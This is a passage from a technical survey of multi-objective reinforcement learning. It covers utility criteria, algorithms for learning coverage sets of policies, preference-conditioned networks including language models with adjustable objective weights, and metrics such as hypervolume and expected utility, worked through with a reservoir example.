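Under ESR, counting past rewards always removes the conflict. A plan's expected utility is an average over everything that could happen, so if a different continuation were better after some possible history, including it would have improved the whole plan from the start. With linear utility, past rewards don't affect which continuation is best, and *AETDICE* notes that adding accumulated rewards to the state is then redundant.

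Under SER, an agent that considers the rewards it has already received can end up with lower utility when rewards are random. Suppose the first step gives (10, 0) or (0, 10) with equal probability, and the agent then chooses (3, 3), (5, 0) or (0, 5). The utility is the lower of the two average totals. Always choosing (3, 3) averages (8, 8), for a utility of 8. But an agent that considers its first reward would choose (0, 5) after (10, 0), because its lower total would then be 5 instead of 3. After (0, 10), it would choose (5, 0). These choices average (7.5, 7.5), for a utility of 7.5, because the agent gives up reward to correct an imbalance that would have averaged out anyway.

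Vamplew and Foale describe an earlier proposal for SER, in which the agent counts the expected reward of each transition instead of the reward it received. In the example, the agent would count (5, 5) after the first step and correctly choose (3, 3). This works if only the reward is random. If the two outcomes also lead to different states, each transition has its own expected reward, and the agent makes the same mistake.

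*A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020) analyses a related failure with random transitions. The agent reaches the second state with a total reward of zero whichever route it took, so it can't use the total to coordinate its two choices. It learns to take the indirect route first and the direct route second, although the user would prefer the average result of the reverse order.

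A user who applies SER from a fixed start can avoid these difficulties by evaluating whole policies and keeping to the chosen one. But Rodriguez-Soto points out that algorithms that evaluate policies only from starting states can't show whether a policy is best in every state or only from those. This matters if something pushes the agent into a state outside its plan, so he recommends testing policies in other states as well.

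### Preferences without a utility function

A lexicographic preference ranks the objectives by importance. The user compares two policies on the most important objective and looks at the next one only to break a tie. For example, someone might rank safety above speed, so that no gain in speed makes up for any loss of safety. In the reservoir example, a user who puts irrigation first chooses D, and one who puts power first chooses A.

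No utility function can represent such a preference over all pairs of numbers. Suppose one did, and the first objective was the more important one. For every x between 0 and 1, the user prefers (x, 1) to (x, 0), so there is a gap between the utilities of the two pairs that contains at least one fraction. If x′ is larger than x, the user prefers even (x′, 0) to (x, 1), so the gap for x′ lies above the gap for x and contains a different fraction. Every x would then have its own fraction, which is impossible because there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than there are fractions.

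Both of Rodriguez-Soto's papers cite a corollary by Skalse and Abate for the general proof, but that corollary shows only that no single reward function ranks policies lexicographically, which leaves open whether some non-linear utility function could. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) gives the general result that some lexicographic orderings of value vectors cannot be represented by any real-valued function.

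Lexicographic preferences violate the continuity axiom from the debate about the reward hypothesis. For example, a user who ranks the first objective above the second prefers (1, 1) to (1, 0), and (1, 0) to (0, 1). The axiom requires some lottery between (1, 1) and (0, 1) to be exactly as good as (1, 0). No such lottery exists, because any chance of (0, 1) lowers the average of the first objective below 1, which makes the lottery worse than (1, 0), and without that chance the user gets (1, 1), which is better than (1, 0).

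With finitely many policies, numbering them from worst to best always gives a utility function. For the user who puts irrigation first, 10 × irrigation + power also gives the right order, with scores of 100 for D, 64 for C, 58 for B, 53 for E and 10 for A. But this formula can misrank lotteries over policies. Running B with probability 0.81 and D otherwise gives (6.48, 5.95), which scores about 66. The formula ranks this lottery above C, although the user prefers C because it has slightly more irrigation.

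### Sharing only the best policies

The formula still gives the right winner, because D scores highest even among lotteries. Rodriguez-Soto calls a utility function quasi-representative if it has exactly the same best policies as the user's preference, even if it ranks the other policies differently.

In a finite MOMDP under SER, a lexicographic preference always has a quasi-representative weighted sum. The solid of value vectors has finitely many corners, so any corner with less of the most important objective than the best corner falls short by at least some minimum amount. With a large enough weight on that objective, this loss outweighs any gain in the others. At the reservoir, the user who puts irrigation first needs an irrigation weight above 8/13, and the one who puts power first needs a power weight above 5/7. A convex coverage set contains the best policy for each of them.

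The weight needed depends on the task. If the agent had to choose between (1, 0) and (0.95, 1), with the first objective more important, the formula 10x + y would give 10 and 10.5, so the agent would wrongly choose (0.95, 1). A designer has to guess the weight in advance to train a single policy, but not to learn a convex coverage set.

Rodriguez-Soto also proves more generally that, under SER, a quasi-representative function exists if the user can compare any two results, the user's preferences are transitive, and every state has a best policy. For one starting state, the construction gives a utility of 1 to the best results and 0 to all others. For several starting states, it numbers their best results in order of preference.

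This function is of little use for training. One has to know the best policy to write it down, and an agent can't use it to tell which of two inferior policies is closer to the goal. Subramani and colleagues, like Skalse and Abate, compare whole rankings of policies for a similar reason. Rodriguez-Soto also suggests a looser standard, under which the function's best policies need only come close to the user's preferred result.

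He states the same theorem for ESR, but there it fails. In the one-decision task, suppose (1, 0) means that one village gets a new well and (0, 1) means that another village gets it. A council might prefer a fair coin toss to giving the well to either village outright, and might like a lottery better the closer it is to fair. The council can compare all policies, its preferences don't go in circles, and it has a best policy at p = 0.5. But under ESR, the expected utility is

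p × u(1, 0) + (1 − p) × u(0, 1)

If the two outcomes have different utilities, one of the certain choices is best, and if their utilities are equal, all policies are equally good. So no utility function makes the fair toss the only best policy. Rodriguez-Soto's proof assigns an expected utility to each distribution of returns separately, but the utilities of the individual outcomes already determine these values. Under SER, which applies the utility function to the expected returns, −|x − y| would make the fair toss the only best policy.

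### Is the undominated set the most general solution?

With no assumptions about the utility function, the undominated set contains every policy, so it doesn't help narrow the choice. The claim is more interesting for the Pareto front.

Under SER, if a user always prefers a dominating policy to the one it dominates, any best policy for them is on the front, even if no utility function represents their preferences. This includes lexicographic users. If the user's utility function has no best policy, the front still contains policies as close to the limit as the user wants, because for every policy in a finite MOMDP, some policy on the front is at least as good in every objective.

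The conflict between states doesn't remove the right policies from the front either. In the square-root example, neither (3, 20) nor (4, 1) dominates the other from the first state, and the same is true of (2, 20) and (3, 1) from the second. An agent that stores a front for each state can therefore serve both a user who counts past rewards and one who counts only rewards from the current state onward, provided it knows which kind of user it has.

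Under ESR, the claim is weaker. The council's preference violates the independence axiom, so no utility function under ESR can express it. A coverage set for ESR never has to include lotteries, so it could contain only the two certain choices, both of which the council likes less than the coin toss.

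## How the set of policies is learned

So far, the five reservoir policies have been taken as given. An agent starts with none of them and has to find the useful ones by trial and error, or by computation if it knows the transition probabilities. Some algorithms solve a series of ordinary one-reward problems, each with different weights on the objectives. Others use sets of value vectors in the learning update. Many recent ones train a single neural network that takes the objective weights as an input.

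### One weight at a time

With linear utility, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can find a best policy for any given weights, so the difficulty is choosing the weights. Evenly spaced weights can miss some policies and find others more than once. Suppose the operator solves the reservoir problem for power weights of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and a sixth policy gives (4.4, 8.4). D narrowly beats it at 0.25 and B narrowly beats it at 0.5, so the operator never finds it. At a weight of 0.4, however, the sixth policy has a utility of 6.8, compared with 6.2 for B.

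Optimistic linear support, which Roijers and co-workers developed in the mid-2010s, chooses the weights so that this can't happen. Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2022), in *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features*, build on the method, which works as follows:

1. Put the extreme weights, which give everything to one objective, in a queue.
2. Take the weight with the highest priority from the queue and find a best policy for it.
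3. If the policy's value vector is new, add it to the set and compute the new corner weights. These are the weights at which the best policy in the set changes.
4. Put the new corner weights in the queue. The priority of each is the largest improvement that the results so far still allow there.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the queue is empty.

At the reservoir, this takes five solves:

| Solve | Weight on power | Utility from the set so far | Highest utility still possible | Result |
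|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | – | – | A, with 10 |
| 2 | 0 | – | – | D, with 10 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 5 | 10 | B, with 6.5 |
| 4 | 5/13 | 6.15 | 7.31 | No improvement |
| 5 | 5/7 | 7.14 | 8 | No improvement |

The first two solves establish that no policy gives more than 10 units of power or 10 of irrigation. A policy could still give both, so a utility of 10 is still possible at the corner weight of 0.5. The third solve finds B and establishes that power and irrigation can't add up to more than 13. At 5/13, the best vector that fits all three limits is (3, 10), with a utility of 7.31. At 5/7 it is (10, 3), with a utility of 8. The possible improvement is 1.15 at 5/13 and 0.86 at 5/7, so the algorithm tries 5/13 first. This fourth solve would have found the sixth policy from the example above.

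When the queue is empty, the set is provably complete. The corner weights 5/13 and 5/7 divide the range from 0 to 1 into three intervals, and the set's utility is linear within each. The upper envelope of all policies is convex, so within an interval it can't rise above the straight line between its values at the two ends. The five solves showed that these end values equal the set's utilities, so that line is the set's utility across the interval, and no policy can beat the set there.

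In general, the number of solves is at most proportional to the number of policies in the CCS plus the number of its corner weights. An operator who can accept a small loss can stop early. With a tolerance of 1.2, the reservoir run would end after the third solve, because neither remaining corner weight allows an improvement of more than 1.2.

### Imperfect solves and reused policies

The proof assumes that every solve finds a best policy, which training with neural networks rarely guarantees. If each solve only comes within ε of the best utility for its weight, the final set is still within ε of the best at every weight. Suppose the third solve missed B and returned A, which is 1.5 worse. The algorithm would find no improvement and stop with A and D. This set is never more than 1.5 below the best, so the guarantee holds, but the operator wouldn't know that ε was 1.5, because measuring it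 would require B.

*Sample-Efficient Multi-Objective Learning via Generalized Policy Improvement Prioritization* (Alegre, Bazzan and colleagues, 2023) reports the same problem in Deep Sea Treasure, a standard test in which a submarine trades the value of a treasure against the time needed to reach it. With only 4,000 training steps per round, the 2022 version of optimistic linear support kept adding suboptimal policies and settled on an incomplete set.

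Their remedy relies on generalised policy improvement, a way of combining stored policies. Let Q^π′(s, a) be the value vector for taking action a in state s and following policy π′ afterwards. For weights **w**, the agent chooses the action that reaches the maximum in

maxₐ max_π′ **w** · Q^π′(s, a)

where π′ ranges over all the stored policies. The agent repeats this choice in every state, so it can switch from one stored policy to another during a run. The combined policy is provably at least as good for **w** as the best single policy in the store. In the 2022 experiments on Deep Sea Treasure, three stored policies combined in this way were enough to recover the entire CCS.

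The 2023 algorithm, GPI linear support, ranks corner weights by the improvement this combination already achieves. Optimistic linear support ranks them by the improvement that might be possible, but at the reservoir's last two corners the actual improvement was zero. The newer algorithm also starts each training run from the stored policy that does best at the new weight. At 5/13, it would start from B or D and have nothing left to learn. If every training run finds an optimal policy, the algorithm finds a CCS in finitely many rounds. If every run gets within ε of the optimum, it finds a set that is within ε of the optimum at every weight. In the Deep Sea Treasure test, it quickly reduced the largest loss at any weight to nearly zero.

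Alegre and colleagues also limit the loss at weights for which nobody has trained a policy. For an agent that combines its stored policies, the loss is at most

2/(1 − γ) × (largest reward × distance to the nearest trained weight vector + estimation error)

This limit is loose. With γ = 0.9, reward vectors of length at most 1, a distance of 0.1 and no estimation error, it allows a loss of 2 even though no weighted return can exceed 10.

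The choice of weights also matters when every policy is optimal for the weights it was trained on. The algorithm of Zahavy and colleagues, described earlier, always trains for the reward on which the current set does worst, and stops when this worst case no longer improves. In the reservoir example, if it started with B, the set would do worst at a power weight of 0, so the algorithm would add D. The set would then do worst at a weight of 5/13, where no other policy does better, so the algorithm would stop without adding A. Alegre and colleagues observed in 2022 that it stopped early in Deep Sea Treasure for the same reason.

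### Sets inside the learning update

Convex hull value iteration and Pareto Q-learning don't need a series of separate solves. They change the update at the centre of ordinary reinforcement learning, which for a single reward is

V(s) = maxₐ [r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′)]

where V(s) is the value of state s. With several objectives, each state has a set of value vectors instead of one number, and the update has two steps:

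Q(s, a) = {r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′) : v(s′) ∈ V(s′) for every s′}

V(s) = prune(⋃ₐ Q(s, a))

For every combination of vectors from the sets of the possible next states, one vector per state, the first line averages the vectors and adds the immediate reward. The second line collects the results for all actions and removes the useless ones. Convex hull value iteration keeps only vectors that are best for some weights, while Pareto Q-learning keeps every vector that no other vector dominates. Pareto Q-learning also learns the sets from experience, whereas convex hull value iteration computes them from known transition probabilities. *PA2D-MORL* (Hu and Luo, 2024) traces Pareto Q-learning to a 2014 paper by Van Moffaert and Nowé.

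Suppose the operator makes one extra decision a step before the reservoir task begins, which gives an immediate reward of either (1, 0) or (0, 2). With γ = 0.9, the update turns the four undominated policies into eight vectors:

| Policy afterwards | After (1, 0) | After (0, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 0) | (9, 2) |
| B | (8.2, 4.5) | (7.2, 6.5) |
| C | (4.6, 5.4) | (3.6, 7.4) |
| D | (1, 9) | (0, 11) |

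Pareto pruning removes only (4.6, 5.4), because (7.2, 6.5) dominates it. The set grows from four vectors to seven in one step. Convex pruning starts from A, B and D and keeps (10, 0), (8.2, 4.5), (7.2, 6.5) and (0, 11), so its set grows only from three vectors to four.

An agent running a policy from the set has to track which vector it is pursuing. If the operator picks (7.2, 6.5), the agent takes the action with the reward (0, 2), subtracts that reward from the vector and divides the result by 0.9. This gives (8, 5), so it continues with B. The agent can therefore take different actions in the same state at different times, which makes the policy non-stationary.

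Random transitions make the sets grow much faster, because the number of combinations multiplies with every possible next state, as it does in DIMOQ. Convex pruning helps here too, because a user with linear utility applies the same weights in every next state. Suppose there are two objectives and two next states with three vectors each, which gives nine combinations. As the weights vary, the best vector changes at most twice in each state, so there are at most four changes and convex pruning keeps at most five combinations, while Pareto pruning may have to keep all nine.

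In a task that never ends, the Pareto sets may never stop growing, as in White's example. Estimation errors can also make the sets larger. If two policies have the same true value vector but the agent slightly overestimates a different objective for each, neither appears to dominate the other, and both stay in the set. Exact methods of this kind therefore suit small problems.

### One network for all weights

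A preference-conditioned policy is a neural network that replaces the stored set of policies. It takes the current state and the weights for the objectives as input, and returns an action or a probability for each action. In the usual training procedure, described by De las Heras Molins and colleagues, the algorithm draws new weights at random at the start of each run. The agent acts using these weights, and the update favours actions that led to a high weighted return. After training, the user enters weights and the network acts on them without further learning.

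A network conditioned on the weights can reuse what it learns for one weight on nearby weights, which often require similar behaviour. It also avoids the need to store a growing archive of policies. *UCB-driven Utility Function Search for Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Agapitos and colleagues, 2024) compromises between a single network and an archive by dividing the weights into regions and training a separate conditioned network for each. It uses a statistical model to predict which weights in each region the network should train on next to improve the overall set of policies most.

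Envelope Q-learning, from 2019, brings some of the pruning from set-based methods into a single network. Mu, Luan and Jia (2025), in *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, give its update as

Q(s, a, **w**) ← r(s, a) + γ E[Q(s′, a*, **w***)]

where a* and **w*** are the action and the weights that maximise **w** · Q(s′, a′, **w**′) over all actions a′ and all weights **w**′. An ordinary update would consider only the vectors that the network has learned for **w** itself. Suppose the network's best vector for a power weight of 0.5 is (4, 6), which has a utility of 5 there, but it has already learned (8, 5) for a weight of 0.6. The vector (8, 5) has a utility of 6.5 at a weight of 0.5, so the envelope update uses it there as well. The update provably converges when a table stores the values, but this proof doesn't cover neural networks.

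Unlike optimistic linear support, a conditioned network provides no point at which training is provably complete and no list of policies to inspect, so the operator can learn what it does at a given weight only by running it at that weight. At the reservoir, the network would have to switch abruptly from D to B at a weight of 5/13. If its output changes gradually instead, it may do worse than either policy near that weight.

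An engineer who looks only at the average utility can easily miss such errors. Suppose the network is perfect except that it runs B instead of A for power weights above 5/7. The average utility over all weights falls by about 4%, from 7.75 to 7.46, which the engineer might take for noise, but a user who cares only about power loses 20% of their utility.

The network may also have learned the right policies but attached them to the wrong weights. If it runs A for users who want irrigation and D for users who want power, its value vectors still look like a complete CCS. De las Heras Molins and colleagues warn that an agent can do well on the usual metrics even if it ignores its weights. One of these metrics is calculated as if every user got the best policy in the whole set. *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead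 scores each weight by the policy the network runs for it, which would reveal the error.

### Reaching policies like C

Policy C is not best for any weights, so optimistic linear support can't find it. A network trained on weighted sums can't keep it either, because even if it learned C, further training at any weight would reward switching to A, B or D. The operator who needs 6 units of irrigation and refuses lotteries therefore needs a different kind of algorithm.

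Constraints are one way to reach C. The algorithm looks for the deterministic policy with the most power among those that exceed a given amount of irrigation, then raises the limit to the amount it has just found:

| Irrigation must exceed | Best policy for power |
|---|---|
| No limit | A |
| 0 | B |
| 5 | C |
| 6 | D |
| 10 | None |

In five solves, the algorithm finds all four policies on the Pareto front and establishes that there are no others. With three or more objectives, a single sweep isn't enough because the algorithm has to combine limits on several objectives.

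Another way is to divide up the space of possible results. Once the algorithm has found A and D, any other policy on the front must lie in the square between (0, 0) and (10, 10). Suppose it then finds B. No policy can beat B in both objectives, and policies worse than B in both are useless. Two rectangles remain, one with less power and more irrigation than B and one with more power and less irrigation. The first contains C, and the second is empty. C splits its rectangle into two smaller ones, which are also empty, so the search ends. *Divide and Conquer*, by Röpke and colleagues, uses this idea and chooses a policy within each region with a Chebyshev-type function.

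Both procedures rely on a solver for the individual subproblems, and solving these is the hard part. A problem with a constraint or a Chebyshev function is not an ordinary MDP with the same states, and its best solution is often a lottery. To return C, the solver has to exclude randomness and may have to give the policy memory. If the solver fails to find a policy in a region that contains one, the algorithm wrongly treats that region as empty.

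An algorithm can divide the space and still rely on weighted sums. Hu and Luo divide it by angle and select good policies from every sector, but train each one on a weighted sum. They derive the weights from the policy's current gradients, the directions in which small changes improve each objective, so that one step improves all objectives. Their method spreads the policies over the front without user input, but it doesn't guarantee that one of them will be C.

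Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026), in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, train a conditioned network on a smoothed Chebyshev function:

u(v) = −τ log Σᵢ exp(wᵢ(pᵢ − vᵢ)/τ)

Here p is an optimistic reference point, and the function is close to the ordinary Chebyshev function when τ is small. In a finite MOMDP with stochastic policies, every vector of positive weights has exactly one best value vector, which changes continuously with the weights. With the reference point (10, 10), equal weights and a very small τ, the best result at the reservoir is close to (6.15, 6.15), a lottery between B and D. Shifting the weights moves the best result smoothly along the lines from D to B and from B to A, whereas with a weighted sum it would jump between these three points.

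In each round, the algorithm computes how much a small gain in each objective would raise u and uses these numbers as weights. It then improves the policy for the weighted sum, with a penalty for departing from the previous policy. Without the penalty, the algorithm might jump from D, which provides too little power, to A, which provides too little irrigation, and then back to D. With exact computation, the shortfall in utility after k rounds is at most proportional to 1/k. The method never returns C, because lotteries between B and D dominate it.

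The classes of users that these methods serve are therefore quite different, even though many papers describe their results as a Pareto front:

| Method | Results at the reservoir | Users it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic linear support, convex hull value iteration | A, B, D | Linear utility, or increasing utility under SER with lotteries |
| Network trained on weighted sums | A, B, D if training succeeds | Linear utility, without a proof of completeness |
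| Network trained on the smoothed Chebyshev function | Lotteries between neighbouring policies | Increasing utility under SER with stochastic policies |
| Pareto Q-learning, constraints, division of the result space | A, B, C, D | Increasing utility under SER with deterministic policies |

Users who judge single runs by a non-linear utility function need other methods, such as the algorithms for return distributions described earlier.

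### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

Kubo and colleagues tested their approach on eight discrete-action tasks from MO-Gymnasium, a standard collection of multi-objective test problems. Each method trained for 2 million steps with eight random seeds. The table gives each method's average rank among the six tested, where lower is better. Hypervolume measures how much of the space of results the learned policies dominate, and expected utility is the average utility across users.

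| Method | Hypervolume rank | Expected utility rank |
|---|---|---|
| CMDPI (full method) | 1.75 | 3.12 |
| PCSAC (simpler version) | 3.00 | 3.50 |
| PreCo | 3.75 | 3.38 |
| C-MORL | 4.12 | 3.62 |
| CAPQL | 4.12 | 3.50 |
| Weighted sums | 4.25 | 3.88 |

The full method clearly leads in hypervolume, but its lead in expected utility is within the margin of error, about half a rank for most methods. The small lead in expected utility would be unsurprising if the simulated users had linear utility, as is common for this score, because such users gain nothing from the extra policies between the corners of the front. Ranks don't show how large the differences were.

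On eight simulated robot tasks with continuous actions, Kubo and colleagues used only the simpler version because the full update is hard to keep stable there. Among methods that don't learn a model of the environment, it tied for first in hypervolume with COLA, another recent method, and came just behind COLA in expected utility. Among three methods that learn a model, it had the best average rank on both scores, at 1.25. The model-based version of Alegre and colleagues' 2023 algorithm came last, with an average rank of 3.00.

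Pathare, Laine and Haghir Chehreghani (2026), in *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles*, trained a conditioned policy to choose a simulated truck's speed, following distance and lane on a three-lane motorway. The objectives were safety, the driver's wages and the cost of energy, all expressed in money, so the weights can reflect different wages and energy prices. They used GPI linear support to choose the training weights and trained a single network for 1 million steps in each traffic setting.

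They then tested 500 evenly spaced weight vectors. They calculated that a truck at constant speed has its lowest possible cost, €3.68 for 3 kilometres, at about 24 metres per second. The best learned policies matched this cost per metre in empty, medium and dense traffic. In medium traffic, the method also found more collision-free policies and a wider range of trade-offs than an earlier version of GPI linear support that used a different learning algorithm.

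There are two reasons for caution. The guarantee for combined policies relies on action values, which this network doesn't learn. The truck's algorithm picks the action that gets the highest probability from any of the learned policies, but a policy can give a high probability to a bad action. Also, each policy drove only five test runs. A policy that crashes in one run out of five on average would still complete all five without a crash about a third of the time.

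*PCHC* (2026) uses a conditioned policy to control a humanoid robot. In a fall-recovery task, a special module for feeding the weights into the network raised the hypervolume from 306.02 with a standard design to 313.78 (about 2.5%) and reduced the gaps between neighbouring solutions. According to the paper, the single policy kept the performance of policies trained separately for fixed weights. This result is more important for a user who would otherwise have to store many policies.

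All these agents trained for one kind of environment. Teoh and colleagues varied the starting conditions and dynamics of their test tasks, and evaluated leading algorithms using more than 1,700 days of combined computing time. The algorithms had only limited success in producing good trade-offs across these variations. A set of policies that is complete for a reservoir in normal rainfall may therefore be poor in a drought.

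### A language model for unknown weights

Developers of language models face the same problem when users want different mixtures of helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. The usual procedure is to learn one reward from preferences. *One Model for All* (2026) argues that this commits the model to an average preference that the developer has chosen, and proposes a single training run that lets users set the trade-off later.

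Training a separate model for every set of weights would take a lot of computation. A method that needs less trains one model per objective and averages the models' parameters in proportion to the user's weights. But the averaged model is not itself trained for those weights. In the reservoir example, averaging the parameters of the networks for A and D is not guaranteed to produce B.

*Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) trains a single model called MAESTRO with the weights written into its prompt, for example "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful." A separate reward function scores the finished answer on each objective, and the training reward is the weighted sum of these scores. Users can then request any weights by changing the prompt.

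The main difficulty is which weights to practise. When Lee and colleagues drew mostly balanced weights, the model learned a good range of trade-offs between harmlessness and helpfulness, but the range collapsed for humour and helpfulness. Drawing mostly extreme weights restored it. Since no fixed choice worked for both pairs, they let the distribution of training weights change as the model learns. The aim is

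max over models, min over distributions p, of E[**w** · V(π_**w**)], with **w** drawn from p

where π_**w** is the model's behaviour when the prompt contains **w**. Each round has two steps. The algorithm first draws weights, scores the model's answers and shifts the distribution towards weights with low scores. It then trains the model on weights from the new distribution.

Lee and colleagues tested MAESTRO on two sets of assistant prompts and a summarisation task, with up to three objectives. It achieved the best Pareto front on most tasks, and its lead was largest at the weights that a fixed distribution had left undertrained. Training took 8.95 GPU hours, less than half as many as any alternative and about a tenth as many as training a separate model for each set of weights.

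But a low score doesn't always mean that the model can improve. At the reservoir, the best possible utility is lowest at a power weight of 5/13, where it is about 6.15. Suppose a network achieves this utility but runs B instead of A for a user who cares only about power. That user gets 8 instead of 10, but 8 is still higher than 6.15, so the algorithm would shift training towards 5/13, where the network can't improve. Choosing weights by regret would avoid this, but computing regret requires knowing the best achievable result. MAESTRO limits how far the distribution can narrow, so the other weights still get some training.

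The model also serves only users with linear utility. With weights of 80% and 20%, a helpful enough answer can make up for some harm, and so can a very harmless answer elsewhere. A user who wants every answer to stay below a certain level of harm can't express this with any weights in the prompt.

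## Measuring how good a learned set is

Training often produces an incomplete coverage set, so researchers need a way to compare incomplete ones. Suppose one algorithm returns {A, B, D} at the reservoir and another returns {B, C}. A user with linear utility never does worse with the first set. An operator who needs 6 units of irrigation and refuses lotteries gets 4 units of power from the second set and none from the first. Any score that ranks the two sets has to weigh such users against each other, and the common measures do this differently:

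| Measure | {A, B, D} | {B, C} | Better set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume from (0, 0) | 40 | 44 | {B, C} |
| Hypervolume from (−1, −1) | 61 | 59 | {A, B, D} |
| Expected linear utility, uniform weights | 7.75 | 6.60 | {A, B, D} |
| Largest loss to a linear user | 0 | 4 | {A, B, D} |
| Sparsity (lower counts as better) | 59 | 17 | {B, C} |

*Quality Assessment of MORL Algorithms* (Zintgraf, Kanters et al., 2015) argued that researchers should compare algorithms by user utility and on a wide range of problems. Most comparisons at the time relied on a few limited benchmarks and on measures that didn't directly express what a user gains. The paper proposed expected utility and maximum utility loss as measures, along with a more general benchmark.

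### Hypervolume

The hypervolume of a set S is the volume of all results that at least one of its policies matches or exceeds, down to a reference point r:

HV(S, r) = volume of ⋃ {z : r ≤ z ≤ V(π)}, over all π in S

With two objectives, the volume is an area. Each policy covers a rectangle between r and its value vector, and overlapping area counts once. With r = (0, 0), B covers 8 × 5 = 40. A and D cover nothing because each has a result of 0, so {A, B, D} scores 40. C covers 4 × 6 = 24, of which 4 × 5 = 20 is already inside B's rectangle, so {B, C} scores 40 + 24 − 20 = 44.

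From (−1, −1), every rectangle is one unit longer in both directions, and A and D now count. Cutting the areas into vertical strips gives

{A, B, D}: 1 × 11 + 8 × 6 + 2 × 1 = 61

{B, C}: 5 × 7 + 4 × 6 = 59

If the reference point is (−x, −x), {A, B, D} scores higher whenever x is above 2/3. *Dominance Move* (2017) has a similar example, in which one set scores 44 to the other's 40 with one reference point, and 48 to the other's 49 with a different one.

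Published conventions for choosing the point can give different results for the reservoir. *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026) takes the worst value of each objective among the undominated solutions and subtracts a tenth of the range, which gives (−1, −1) here. Teoh and colleagues rescale each objective so that the optimal front runs from 0 to 1, and use (0, 0). The two sets then score 0.40 and 0.44. Their final measure divides each score by that of the optimal front, which is also 0.44, so {B, C} gets a perfect 1 even though it lacks both A and D. With two objectives, the ends of the front never add to the score under this convention.

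*How to Evaluate Solutions in Pareto-based Search-Based Software Engineering?* (2020) recommends choosing the hypervolume reference point to suit the user's preferences. Hypervolume tends to favour compromises at a bend in the front, like B. For users who prefer extremes, the paper suggests a reference point one range below the worst value on each objective. In the reservoir example this point is (−10, −10), which gives {A, B, D} a hypervolume of 340, compared with 284 for the other set.

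Hypervolume's main strength is that it respects Pareto dominance. If one set covers everything that another covers and more, it has a higher hypervolume, as long as all the value vectors are above the reference point in every objective. *LEMUR* (2026) calls hypervolume the only common measure with this property. Expected linear utility lacks it, because adding C to {A, B, D} leaves that score unchanged. Researchers can also calculate hypervolume without knowing the true front, though this takes a lot of computation when there are many objectives.

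### The users behind the hypervolume

*Multi-objective optimisation via the R2 utilities* (Tu, Kantas and colleagues, 2023) shows that hypervolume is an expected utility for a particular population of users. Hypervolume therefore relies on assumptions about the utility function, although *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023) repeats a common division between utility-based measures, which make such assumptions, and axiomatic measures such as hypervolume, which are said to make none.

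With two objectives, each user has a direction λ = (λ₁, λ₂), drawn uniformly from the quarter circle of positive directions with length 1. The user's utility is

u(v) = (π/4) · minᵢ (max(0, vᵢ − rᵢ) / λᵢ)²

where π is the number 3.14…, not a policy. The hypervolume of a set is the average utility these users get when each picks the best policy for them. Every user wants gains over the reference point in a fixed proportion and places no value on a surplus in one objective. With the reference point (0, 0), a user who wants equal gains gets about 39.3 from B, 25.1 from C and nothing from A or D. Moving the reference point changes what counts as a gain, and so changes the users.

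When one set dominates another, this hardly matters, because nobody who wants more of each objective is worse off with the dominating set. But neither {A, B, D} nor {B, C} dominates the other, so ranking them by hypervolume means treating these users as stand-ins for the real ones. Few designers would describe their users this way, particularly since these users' utility quadruples when all gains double.

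The mismatch is worst when the designer knows that utility is linear. Hayes and colleagues consider hypervolume inapplicable in that case, because it rises even when the added policies are ones that no user with linear utility needs. With the reference point at (0, 0), adding C to {A, B, D} raises the hypervolume from 40 to 44 but helps no such user. Adding A to {B, D} leaves the hypervolume unchanged, even though a user who cares only about power gains 2 units.

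### Expected utility and the choice of weights

Expected utility makes the population explicit. If P is a probability distribution over utility functions, the score is

EU(S) = E[max over π in S of u(V(π))], with u drawn from P

This is the expected utility of selection from earlier, now used to grade algorithms. For linear utility and a power weight w that is uniform between 0 and 1, {A, B, D} scores the 7.75 calculated before. With {B, C}, a user picks C for w below 0.2 and B above, so the score is

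∫₀^0.2 (6 − 2w) dw + ∫_0.2^1 (5 + 3w) dw = 1.16 + 5.44 = 6.60

The difference of 1.15 is the extra utility that a user gets, on average, from the first set. Expected utility therefore suits a system that will serve many users, or one user whose weights change often.

The result of this comparison depends on the assumption of linear utility. {A, B, D} is a convex coverage set, so {B, C} cannot have higher expected utility under any distribution over linear weights. Suppose, however, that some users need 6 units of irrigation, refuse lotteries, and have a utility equal to their power if the need is met and 0 otherwise. Their utility is 4 with {B, C} and 0 with {A, B, D}. If they make up more than about 22% of users and the rest have linear utilities with uniformly distributed weights, {B, C} has the higher expected utility.

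Even among users with linear utility functions, a uniform distribution over weights is an assumption about what people want. It implies that 20% of users put at least 90% of the weight on a single objective when there are two objectives, but only 3% do when there are three. This assumption can determine which set scores higher when the scores are close. Under uniform weights, {A, D} scores slightly higher than {B, D}, but if w is uniform between 0.25 and 0.75, {B, D} scores higher, at 6.74 to 6.25.

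Researchers rarely base the distribution on evidence about users. Tu and colleagues say that the uniform weights in the R2 metric, a related measure, were chosen mostly for convenience. Teoh and colleagues also use uniform weights. *One Policy, Many Styles* (2026), a paper about controlling humanoid robots, draws weights from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 0.5 to match the weights used in training. With two objectives, about 41% of users would then put at least 90% of the weight on one of them, and the reservoir scores would become 8.34 and 6.69. Matching the training distribution is a fair way to test how well an agent learned what it was trained on, but it isn't evidence that users have these weights.

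### Changing the units

The meaning of a weight depends on the units, so a score based on uniform weights depends on them too. If the operator measures power in units twice as large, {B, D} scores higher than {A, D} under uniform weights, 5.89 to 5.83. Teoh and colleagues don't normalise the objectives for expected utility because, they argue, the utility functions should already reflect how much each objective matters. This is right for weights that a stakeholder chose with the units in mind, but not for uniform weights, which contain no information about how much each objective matters.

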